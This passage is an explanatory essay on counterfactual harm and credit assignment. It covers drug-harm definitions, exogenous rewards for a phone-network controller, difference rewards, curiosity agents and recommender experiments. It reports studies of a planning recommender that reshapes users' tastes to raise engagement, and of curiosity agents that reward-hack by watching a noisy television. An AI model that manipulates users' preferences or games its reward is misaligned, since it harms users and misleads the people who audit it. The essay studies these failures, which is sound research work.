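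In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a recommended drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, Richens's formula compares the prescription with itself and gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues count the patient as harmed. Richens and colleagues reply that people who ask whether a drug did harm usually mean compared with taking no drug, and with that default their formula also counts the patient as harmed. This is a fair reply, but it means that the verdict can depend on which default is chosen.

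The two accounts also differ on the safe drug. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any available alternative, so on their account the safe drug harms a patient who dies on it but would have lived on the risky one. Of the 20 people in 100 who die on the safe drug, 16 have no allergy to the risky drug and would have survived on it. Of the 20 who die on the risky drug, 16 would have survived on the safe one. By this count, each drug harms 16 people in 100. The drugs differ in harm again if the only alternative in the model is to give no treatment.

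Richens and colleagues give another counterexample. A soldier is drowning and his officer stays on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so he dies either way. But the sniper who was waiting for a rescue attempt never fired. Halpern's definition allows us to hold that fact fixed, in which case a rescue would have succeeded and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens's formula gives zero harm, which seems right if the question is what the officer should have done.

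Comparing welfare with a default level can also miss harm that someone else repairs. If a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it, Bob is back at his usual level of welfare, so on Beckers's account the thief did not harm him. Richens and colleagues can count the theft as harm by leaving the colleague's response out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to leave out.

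Their example of a self-driving car shows why they distinguish harm from strict harm. The car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its passenger, Bob. A collision would have injured him more severely. The car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob believes that he could have avoided both the fence and the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the harm was strict. Under Richens's formula, with doing nothing as the default, the car's action would count as a benefit.

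### Should decisions rest on what no trial can show?

Dawid and Senn call the use of such counterfactuals in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Nobody can observe, before or after the decision, what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment. They also argue that choosing the treatment with the best survival rate saves the most people, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently must lead to more deaths. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the same point about policies that give extra weight to harm. They add that nobody could check from the results whether such a policy had achieved its aim.

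Suppose a new version of the risky drug cures 85% of patients and kills 15%, half of whom would have lived without it. With λ = 1 its score is 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, so the agent still chooses the safe drug, and five more patients in every hundred die than with the new one.

The men in Mueller and Pearl's example would fare even worse. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit. The drug benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21, the doctor withholds it, and only 21% of the men recover instead of 49%.

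But the harm figure is also useful because it shows that the drug suits some men and not others. In this example, the men's own preferences show which men it suits, and 70% recover if each man gets the treatment he would choose. A statistician who rejects counterfactuals can reach the same policy by treating a man's preference as one more characteristic, like his age. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, adding records of patients' own choices improves decisions exactly when it raises the lower bound on harm.

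Mueller and Pearl objected to the suggestion that a rational person might ignore counterfactuals altogether. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answered that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, so both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. The improved risky drug is a controversial case, where the dispute is partly about values. Patients may reasonably accept a somewhat greater risk from the disease to avoid a drug that might kill them. They would still need an estimate of how often the drug kills people who would have lived without it, which the trial can't provide.

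*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that some counterfactual concerns avoid this problem. A judge must decide whether to release, supervise or detain someone after an arrest. The judge may regret a harsh decision if a more lenient one would have led to no crime. This regret depends on the outcome of one alternative at a time, so it can be estimated without knowing how a person's possible outcomes are related. The judge may also place an extra penalty on releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two outcomes for the same person, so it has the same problem as k.

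Sawant and Stensrud (2025) find a further problem when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, they rank six outcomes for a tuberculosis patient from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

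At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. The doctor would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. The average outcome is 3.5 for all three options.

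The circle arises because each comparison uses the current treatment as its default and ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. Richens's score uses the same default for every option, so each option gets a single number and the ranking can't go in a circle. In medicine, though, the natural default is the current standard of care, which changes whenever doctors adopt a better treatment.

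## A network controller rewarded for traffic it does not control

A drug trial can measure a drug's average effect without knowing which patients would have recovered anyway, because chance differences between patients average out when there are enough of them. An agent that learns by trial and error relies on the same averaging, but it tries its actions one at a time in a world that keeps changing. When a good result follows an action, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that action, even if the action didn't cause the result.

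*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes a controller for a mobile-phone network. The controller sets the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which depends on news, special events and road accidents. The controller therefore gets false credit on quiet days and false blame on busy ones.

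### How long averaging takes

Suppose one setting is worth 1 point more than another, and traffic moves the reward up and down with a standard deviation of 100. If the controller tries each setting n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 100 · √(2/n). For a difference of 1 point to equal two standard errors, we need

100 · √(2/n) = 1/2, so n = 80,000

At one trial an hour, testing both settings takes about 18 years. After 100 trials of each, the standard error is still about 14 points, and the worse setting looks better 47% of the time.

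The number of trials required grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the controller could remove 90% of the swings, leaving a standard deviation of 10, it would need only 800 trials of each setting.

### Splitting the state and the reward

Dietterich and his co-authors remove the swings by splitting the state into a part x that the agent can't influence and a part e that it can. They call these exogenous and endogenous. They split the reward in the same way:

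P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

The first equation allows traffic to affect the rest of the network but lets nothing flow back, so the next value of x depends only on its present value. If both equations hold, the most reward the agent can expect also splits in two:

V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

V_exo is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when the agent compares two actions. This proves the theorem that any policy that is optimal for r_end alone is also optimal for the full reward. The method only has to identify the part of the reward that would be the same in every history, so unlike an impact measure, it doesn't need to simulate a history in which the agent did nothing.

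When nobody knows which variables are exogenous, an algorithm can look for them in recorded data. It searches for combinations of state variables whose next value, given their present value, barely depends on the action or the rest of the state. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from these variables alone, and the agent learns from the part of the reward that the regression doesn't predict.

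Dietterich and colleagues tested this in a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 network cells. The agents that learned from the endogenous reward settled on a policy after 165 steps. By then, an agent that learned from the full reward had achieved 73% of their improvement over the manufacturer's settings, and it needed 90 more steps to catch up. The saving is useful but small compared with what the arithmetic above would allow. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), a later paper on the method by Trimponias and Dietterich, gives the same theorem under the same condition, that the reward splits into a sum.

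Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always help. Let B_x and B_e be the total exogenous and endogenous rewards in one episode. The variance of their sum is Var(B_x) + Var(B_e) + 2 Cov(B_x, B_e), so removing B_x reduces the variance only if

Var(B_x) > −2 Cov(B_x, B_e)

This fails if the two rewards tend to move in opposite directions and partly cancel. The researchers built such a case, with 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. As they predicted, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward. But the agents that used the search algorithms learned about as fast as the full-reward agent, because the algorithms had found further exogenous variation that the researchers had unknowingly included.

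### Why the controller must still see the traffic

It is tempting to delete the exogenous variables altogether, since the agent can't change them. But x still appears in r_end(e, x, a) and in the equation for e′, so the best action may depend on it. Suppose quiet and busy hours are equally common, and two settings leave these shares of users with low bandwidth:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
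| Quiet hour | 2% | 3% |
| Busy hour | 42% | 40% |

We can treat setting A's results as the exogenous reward, −2 in a quiet hour and −42 in a busy one. Subtracting it removes the 40-point swing and leaves 0 for setting A in both hours, and −1 for setting B in a quiet hour and +2 in a busy one. A controller that sees the traffic learns to use A in quiet hours and B in busy ones, which leaves 21% of users with low bandwidth on average. A controller that can't see the traffic has to pick one setting for all hours, and it picks B, which leaves 21.5% with low bandwidth.

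In the 2018 experiments, every agent saw the whole state, and only the reward differed.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, also use the split when an agent already knows how its own actions work. A reservoir manager can't control the rain but knows that tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. After one day of rain, the manager can therefore work out what each possible release would have led to from each starting level. These counterfactuals are exact because the manager has measured the only source of chance. With 50 levels and 10 possible releases, one day's rain updates 500 estimates instead of one.

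They prove an upper bound on regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning. With S_x exogenous states, S_e controllable states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the leading term falls from H²√(S_x · S_e · A · K) to H²√(S_x · K), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the reservoir, this shrinks the term by a factor of √500, or about 22. The agent also doesn't need to try actions just to gather information, because the rain falls in the same way whatever it does. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies the same question using the example of a shop that controls its stock but not the demand. But the agent must see the exogenous variable every time. A shop that records only its sales doesn't learn how many customers came after it sold out.

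### What a wrong split hides

If the designer or the algorithm wrongly classes a variable as uncontrollable, the agent loses credit for everything it achieves through that variable. Suppose 20% of callers have low bandwidth when a cell has 1,000 callers, and 18% when it has 900. One setting moves 100 of the 1,000 callers to another band that has room for them. If the designer has classed the number of callers as uncontrollable, the regression predicts 18% from the lower number, so the setting's remaining reward is zero even though it helped. The designer could not detect this mistake from the agent's reward.

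It is easy to mistake a variable the agent affects for one it does not affect. In the reservoir, the net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the surface area, and the surface area depends on the water level that the manager controls. To treat the inflow as outside the manager's control, Maran and colleagues have to assume nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. An action can also affect a variable only indirectly, through another part of the state. The faster of the two search algorithms from 2018 first looks for direct effects, so it checks each candidate again against the rest of the state before accepting it.

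The researchers set that check's tolerance at 0.05, so by their formula a single correlation of 0.2 scores 0.04 and passes. Some tolerance is unavoidable with limited data, but when a controller's effects are small compared with the traffic, the check can miss them. The method can also fall short when the reward doesn't split into a sum. If traffic multiplies the effect of a setting instead of adding to it, much of the variation from traffic stays in the part of the reward the agent learns from.

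### Subtracting what the group would have earned

For an agent in a group, the other agents are part of the background too. If a hundred controllers all receive the performance of the whole network as their reward, each one's own effect is lost among the effects of the other 99. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's answer was the difference reward, which subtracts what the group would have earned if one agent's action had been replaced:

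Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the group's reward, z is everyone's actions, and the second term replaces agent i's action with a fixed one, cᵢ, and keeps the others the same. Suppose 9,412 users have good service this hour, and 9,409 would have had it if controller 7 had used the standard setting. Controller 7's difference reward is 3. In the next hour fewer people call, and the figures are 6,120 and 6,117. The group's reward has fallen by 3,292, but controller 7 still gets 3.

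The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a version that compares the agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed one. The choice of cᵢ changes how noisy the reward is but not which action the agent should prefer, unlike the choice of baseline for an impact measure, which determines whether the agent steals the sushi.

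*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tests the idea on agents that each choose a night of the week to go to a bar, where the group's reward depends on how many turn up each night. Agents given either the group's reward or the difference reward eventually found the best arrangement. Those given the group's reward took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as those given the difference reward, and 6,500 weeks when all the nights counted equally, more than 30 times as long. Agents given a third reward, which divided the total among them, did worst.

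If cᵢ means doing nothing, the second term is loosely the group's reward if the agent "had never existed", as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) puts it. But if someone had never come to the bar, others might have chosen different nights, and the formula holds their choices fixed. It also fails, as the inaction baseline did, when two robots strike the same vase. If G is −1 for a broken vase, each robot gets −1 − (−1) = 0, and neither learns to stop. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over different groupings of agents, would give each robot −1/2.

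### Hindsight about luck

The difference reward requires someone to calculate what the group would have earned otherwise. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look for a way to separate skill from luck without a model of the environment. Their example is a girl who plays football with strangers, makes several mistakes, and wins because a teammate is excellent. If she learns only from the result, she will repeat her mistakes.

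Many algorithms adjust a policy in proportion to the return (the total reward after an action) minus the return the agent expected beforehand. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and she expected an even game, the win counts as 1 − 0 = 1 in favour of everything she did. Suppose she now realises that a team with this teammate wins 90% of its games. The expected return becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the win counts for only 0.2. The general formula for the adjustment is

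∇E[G] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Sₜ (Gₜ − V(Xₜ, Φₜ))]

Gₜ is the return after step t, Xₜ is what the agent knew at the time, and Φₜ is what it has since learned about its luck. Sₜ is the change to the policy that would make the chosen action more likely. Mesnard and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average if Φₜ is statistically independent of the action, given Xₜ. The average squared gap between the actual and expected return is then no larger than it would be without hindsight.

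The condition matters because hindsight can reveal the action. Suppose Φₜ includes the team's score in the minutes when the girl had the ball. The expected return then already takes her mistakes into account, so little or nothing remains for her to learn from. If Φₜ reveals both the action and the luck completely, the difference is always zero. The agent treats every outcome as chance and learns nothing, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness. To prevent this, they train a second network to guess the action from Φₜ, and penalize Φₜ whenever it makes the guess easier.

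In one test, an agent can pick up a key in the first room and then collects ten apples in the second. In the third, it earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. The apples are worth 1 point each in some episodes and 10 in others, so their total is 10 or 100 by luck alone. A standard algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, while agents with hindsight learned to do so quickly and consistently. In another test, which mixed several tasks together in each episode, the hindsight agents solved all of them within 500 million steps. The standard algorithm still failed on the tasks with small rewards after 2 billion steps.

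Hindsight can also hurt performance. In a simpler test with almost no noise, the hindsight agent did worse than it had with more noise. Φₜ still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to luck.

The researchers also showed that V(Xₜ, Φₜ), calculated separately for each action, gives a true counterfactual average if we also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only if no causal path makes them dependent. This is consistent with the earlier point that recorded transitions can't settle counterfactuals, because the average covers all histories with the same Φₜ, not the one history that took place. Faithfulness excludes the earlier example of the cat on the windowsill or the sofa, where the breakage is statistically independent of the vacuuming and could pass as luck, although the robot's choice decides it every time.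 Treating the breakage as luck does no harm to a robot that is learning, since vacuuming makes no difference on average, but an auditor who did the same would be wrong.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a related method on an agent that first chooses between two branches. On the first, its last action, almost 100 steps later, decides whether it earns 1 point. On the second, a coin toss soon decides the reward and no later action matters. The first branch is worth twice as much to an agent that acts well, but agents trained with methods that can't assign credit over a long delay choose the second. When the rewards were very noisy, the new method beat all the others, because it subtracts the counterfactual outcome from the actual one, which cancels the noise they share. With less noise, it did not outperform all of them.

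### Curiosity and the noisy television

Background changes can mislead an agent even when nobody else's reward is involved. Designers sometimes give an agent extra reward for surprise, often measured by how badly it predicted what came next, so that it explores places where task rewards are rare. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that if an outcome is random, even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the outcome's entropy. Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. Each press brings 10 bits of surprise no matter how many times the agent has pressed it, whereas a new corridor stops being surprising after a few visits, so the agent has a reason to stay and press the button. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking.

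One remedy is to reward surprise only about things the agent can affect, much as the network controller learns only from the endogenous reward. This works for a television that changes by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how it fails once the agent holds the remote control. The screen no longer counts as background because the agent causes the picture to change, yet the agent can't control which picture appears.

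Another method, random network distillation, measures how unfamiliar the current picture is instead of how hard the next one was to predict. An agent that uses it stops watching a television with a few preset pictures, but could keep watching forever if the television always showed new ones.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near such screens an open problem. It returns to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction errors. Static is as hard to predict after a thousand presses as after one, so an agent that has stopped improving earns nothing more by watching it.

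## A recommender system whose users change by themselves

The traffic on a phone network doesn't depend on the controller's settings, so the controller can subtract the traffic's share of the reward. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products each user sees, can't do the same with its users' tastes, because they depend partly on what it shows. Tastes also change as people grow older, make friends and hear about things elsewhere.

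It is hard to tell whether a recommender caused even a single click. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) considers someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. This shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, but analysts counted such clicks when they estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity.

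Changes in taste are even harder to attribute, because nobody can observe tastes directly. Suppose 100 people join a video site and 10 of them like true-crime videos. A year later, 30 do. If a popular television series would have raised the number to 28 anyway, the site's recommender added two fans, but if the number would otherwise have been 12, it added 18. The natural preference shift is the change that would have happened without the recommender, and the induced preference shift is the change the recommender causes.

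A critic who blames the site for all 20 new fans is also blaming it for the television series' effect. But if the company attributes all 20 to the series, it may be excusing manipulation as ordinary change. Even a steady count of 10 fans would not rule out manipulation, since 18 more people might have taken up true crime if the site had not kept steering them to something else.

Economists know a version of this problem. Someone who watches one thriller after another may have acquired the taste from the first film or always had it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, traces the question to James Heckman's work in 1981.

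### Forecasting tastes under a new recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating these shifts before a company deploys a new recommender. They focus mainly on systems that learn to maximize long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so such a system can increase engagement by changing what its users want.

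The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The dot product uₜ · x gives the user's engagement with the item, which is high when the two lists match. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one.

The logs contain slates and choices but no preferences. The researchers therefore have to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. In their experiment it is

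P(the user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β u · x)

where β measures how consistently users pick what suits them. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the next preferences, and the rule converts the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that users actually made. In this way it learns how preferences move, although it never sees any.

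The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a slate, and the simulated user picks an item. The simulation adds that item to the history and repeats the process. The researchers run the simulation many times to forecast how users' preferences will change.

To judge the forecast, they compare it with shifts that they take to be safe. If u*ₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift, the gap is

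D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u*ₜ]

This is how much more users like their chosen items than they would have if their tastes had changed only in the safe way. Carroll and colleagues use two versions of u*. The first, u₀, is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. The second, u_rnd, is the preferences the user would have formed under random recommendations, which they use to estimate the natural shift.

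Suppose preferences and items are arrows of length one, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user's preferences start at 130° and would have drifted to 100° under random recommendations, but the recommender has moved them to 270° and now shows her a video at 270°. Her engagement is 1, the maximum, so by that measure alone she looks perfectly satisfied. With her initial preferences, her engagement with the same video would have been cos 140°, or −0.77, and with her natural preferences, at 100°, it would have been cos 170°, or −0.98. The gaps are 1.77 and 1.98.

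Subtracting a weight λ times each gap from engagement gives

(1 − 2λ) E[x · u] + λ E[x · u₀] + λ E[x · u_rnd]

The researchers trained with λ = 1/3, which weights all three terms equally. The three terms add up to a score of 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75 for the video at 270°. If the recommender had left the user at 130° and shown her a video at 130°, the score would have been 1 + 1 + 0.87 = 2.87.

### The simulated experiment

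Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking it required knowing users' true preferences. These users began with tastes near 130° and tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were most predictable when their tastes were near 80° or 270°. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' tastes there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories and kept another 2,500 for testing.

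The experiment compared myopic agents, which look only at the next choice, with agents that use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The table shows the average total score per user for agents trained on the true simulated users. Each column after the first gives the score of the user's chosen items under a different set of preferences.

| Agent | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
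|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning agent without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users' tastes to one spot. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. The myopic agent pushed users in the same direction as the planning agent, but less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't remove the problem. A short horizon can even create a problem, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

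The penalty reduced the planning agent's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree. The high sum in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because that agent was trained to maximize the sum. It shows that an agent can learn to stay close to the safe shifts, but it doesn't show that those shifts are the right ones.

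A real company would have to train and test its agent on the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the planning agent scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, measured on the true simulated users. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the score without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. It also estimated that users with naturally formed tastes would have mildly liked what the agent without the penalty showed them (1.48), but they would have disliked it (−1.83). Both errors would have led an auditor who relied on the model to judge this manipulative agent too leniently.

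The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real people's tastes probably change in more complicated ways. The method also depends on an assumed rule for how users choose. It still worked fairly well when that rule was somewhat wrong. Worse rules tended to predict choices less accurately, which a company could notice in its own data.

### Three doubtful baselines

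Using the initial preferences is a starting-state baseline, so it counts all of a user's growth against the recommender. If a girl joins a video site to watch cartoons and later prefers history lectures, the penalty gives the system a reason to keep showing her cartoons, which is interference. In the table, the planning agent with the penalty scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones, which suggests this kind of interference.

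*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer and want more if he saw them. An agent that maximizes his engagement at each moment loses 100 points by showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after that, so the total from converting him is positive from the third step. An agent that follows his initial preferences instead doesn't convert him. But if Bob was already a believer when the agent learned his preferences, it keeps him one, and draws him back in if he loses interest.

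Following a user's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him in that life.

Random recommendations at least allow tastes to change. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely from it, but no such people exist, so they use random slates instead. However, a random feed also influences tastes. If 70% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and some viewers will acquire a taste for it. The site may have so much gossip because its old recommender rewarded people for making it. In that case, the baseline already includes the effects of a recommender,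 which it is supposed to help measure.

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives for agents whose users can change, and finds faults in all of them. One forbids the agent to alter the natural course of a user's preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, this allows only inaction. Another accepts a policy only if every version of the user likes it at least as well as inaction, which in Bob's case again leaves only inaction. That is too strict for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these partly to change. A penalty that permits some influence seems more practical, but then somebody has to decide which influence is acceptable.

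The third difficulty is that most users are not new. The preferences of someone who has used a recommender for ten years may already have changed a lot, and a forecast that starts from today counts the changed preferences as the user's own. Carroll and colleagues suggest using one network to estimate the user's initial preferences from later choices, and a second to predict how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the first day.

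These are the same steps as in the traffic example at the start: infer the hidden facts, change one thing, and run the history again. But the traffic jam was evidence about a single morning, while here a choice made in the tenth year is weak evidence of the user's tastes in the first, and weaker the more the system has changed the user. The network's training data also includes only people who were using some recommender, so its predictions of how anyone develops without one are guesses. Users may also have spent years on another site before their first day on this one, so a recommender may already have shaped their initial tastes.

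### Experiments on real users

Researchers can keep tastes fixed by replacing users with bots. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes bots that watch the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube treats them like that person. This helps show what the recommender offers, but a bot has no tastes that could change.

With real users, researchers can account for natural shifts by randomly assigning people to two feeds. Both groups live through the same news and television series, so the changes these cause cancel in the comparison. The result describes the group on average and doesn't show what happened to any one person.

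Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as one that moved constructive posts up and insults down. After up to six months, the new feeds had lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the effect equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect is still small, and only two of the five feeds had a statistically significant effect on their own. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

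In another experiment, the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people started with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Among the 24% who had been using the chronological feed before the study, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their views.

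An auditor who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it didn't influence anyone's politics. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. So the algorithm can still influence what someone sees after they return to the chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

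*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with Duolingo, a language-learning app. Long-term users who stop for a week lose very little of the language, but this doesn't show that the app taught them very little.

This is a problem for studies that pay people to leave a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some stayed away for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved an index of emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. People spent most of the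 time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, on other phone apps, so the study partly compared one recommender with another.

Breaks can also change what people want. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), people who left Facebook for four weeks used it much less after they were free to return.

Experiments on individuals also miss influence that spreads between them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users saw a message that let them announce they had voted and showed how many others had done the same. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals who did and didn't see the message would have measured less than a fifth of the effect. Friends in the control group would also have reduced the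 measured difference, because they voted more too.

Stray and colleagues accept that their design can't measure such effects, but expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce hostility further, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. This forecast is plausible but untested, and Bak-Coleman and his co-authors point out that feedback in a network can also weaken or reverse an effect. Assigning whole clusters of friends to the same feed would capture some of this influence, but not the part that reaches the entire country.

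### How far a firm could move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask what a firm could do to its users instead of what it has done. They define a firm's performative power as

P = max over actions f of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, z(u) describes user u as things stand, and z_f(u) describes the same user if the firm took action f, such as adopting a new ranking. The function dist measures how far apart the two are. (The paper uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

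Suppose z is the number of minutes a day that someone spends on extremist videos, and the firm has two users and two possible new rankings. The first ranking would add 10 minutes for each user. The second would add 30 minutes for one and remove 30 for the other. The average change is 10 minutes for the first ranking and zero for the second. Power instead uses the average distance, which counts movement in both directions. That is 10 minutes for the first ranking and 30 for the second, so the firm's power is the larger value, 30. In an ordinary experiment, the second ranking's effects would cancel out.

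Nobody can observe both z(u) and z_f(u) for one person, just as nobody can observe a patient both with and without a drug. But the average distance is never smaller than the size of the average change, so an experiment with any one ranking gives a minimum for the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues calculate such a minimum from a study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase on the second position's rate of about 0.023. The calculation assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect what another does, which is reasonable for search advertisements but not for the voting message.

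The measure also bounds how much a firm can gain by steering people. A firm that wants to predict its users accurately can fit a model to their present behaviour, or also push them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The paper proves that the second approach reduces the average prediction error by at most 4LP, where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. A firm with little power therefore has little reason to manipulate anyone. In the paper's simplest model of competition, two firms that offer the same service both have zero power.

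However, a firm's power is not evidence of what it did. A site that could double its users' viewing of extremist videos has great power even if it never tries. A firm may also have little power left because it has already used it. If X's users keep their views when its algorithm is switched off, switching it off adds almost nothing to X's measured power, even if the algorithm helped form those views. Power doesn't measure harm either, because a site could also use it to reduce viewing of extremist videos. Hardt and colleagues suggest that regulators use measurements of power to decide which markets to investigate.

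*Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the same definition can also measure the effect of something a firm has already done. This requires knowing what users would have been like without that action. Gauthier and his co-authors could estimate this for X only because about a quarter of their participants were not using the algorithm when the study began.

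## A failed treatment shared by a clinician, an AI adviser and the disease

X's algorithm had part of its effect by changing whom its users later chose to follow. Similarly, when several decision-makers treat a hospital patient in turn, each treatment affects both the patient and what the others do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates an intensive-care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI adviser recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

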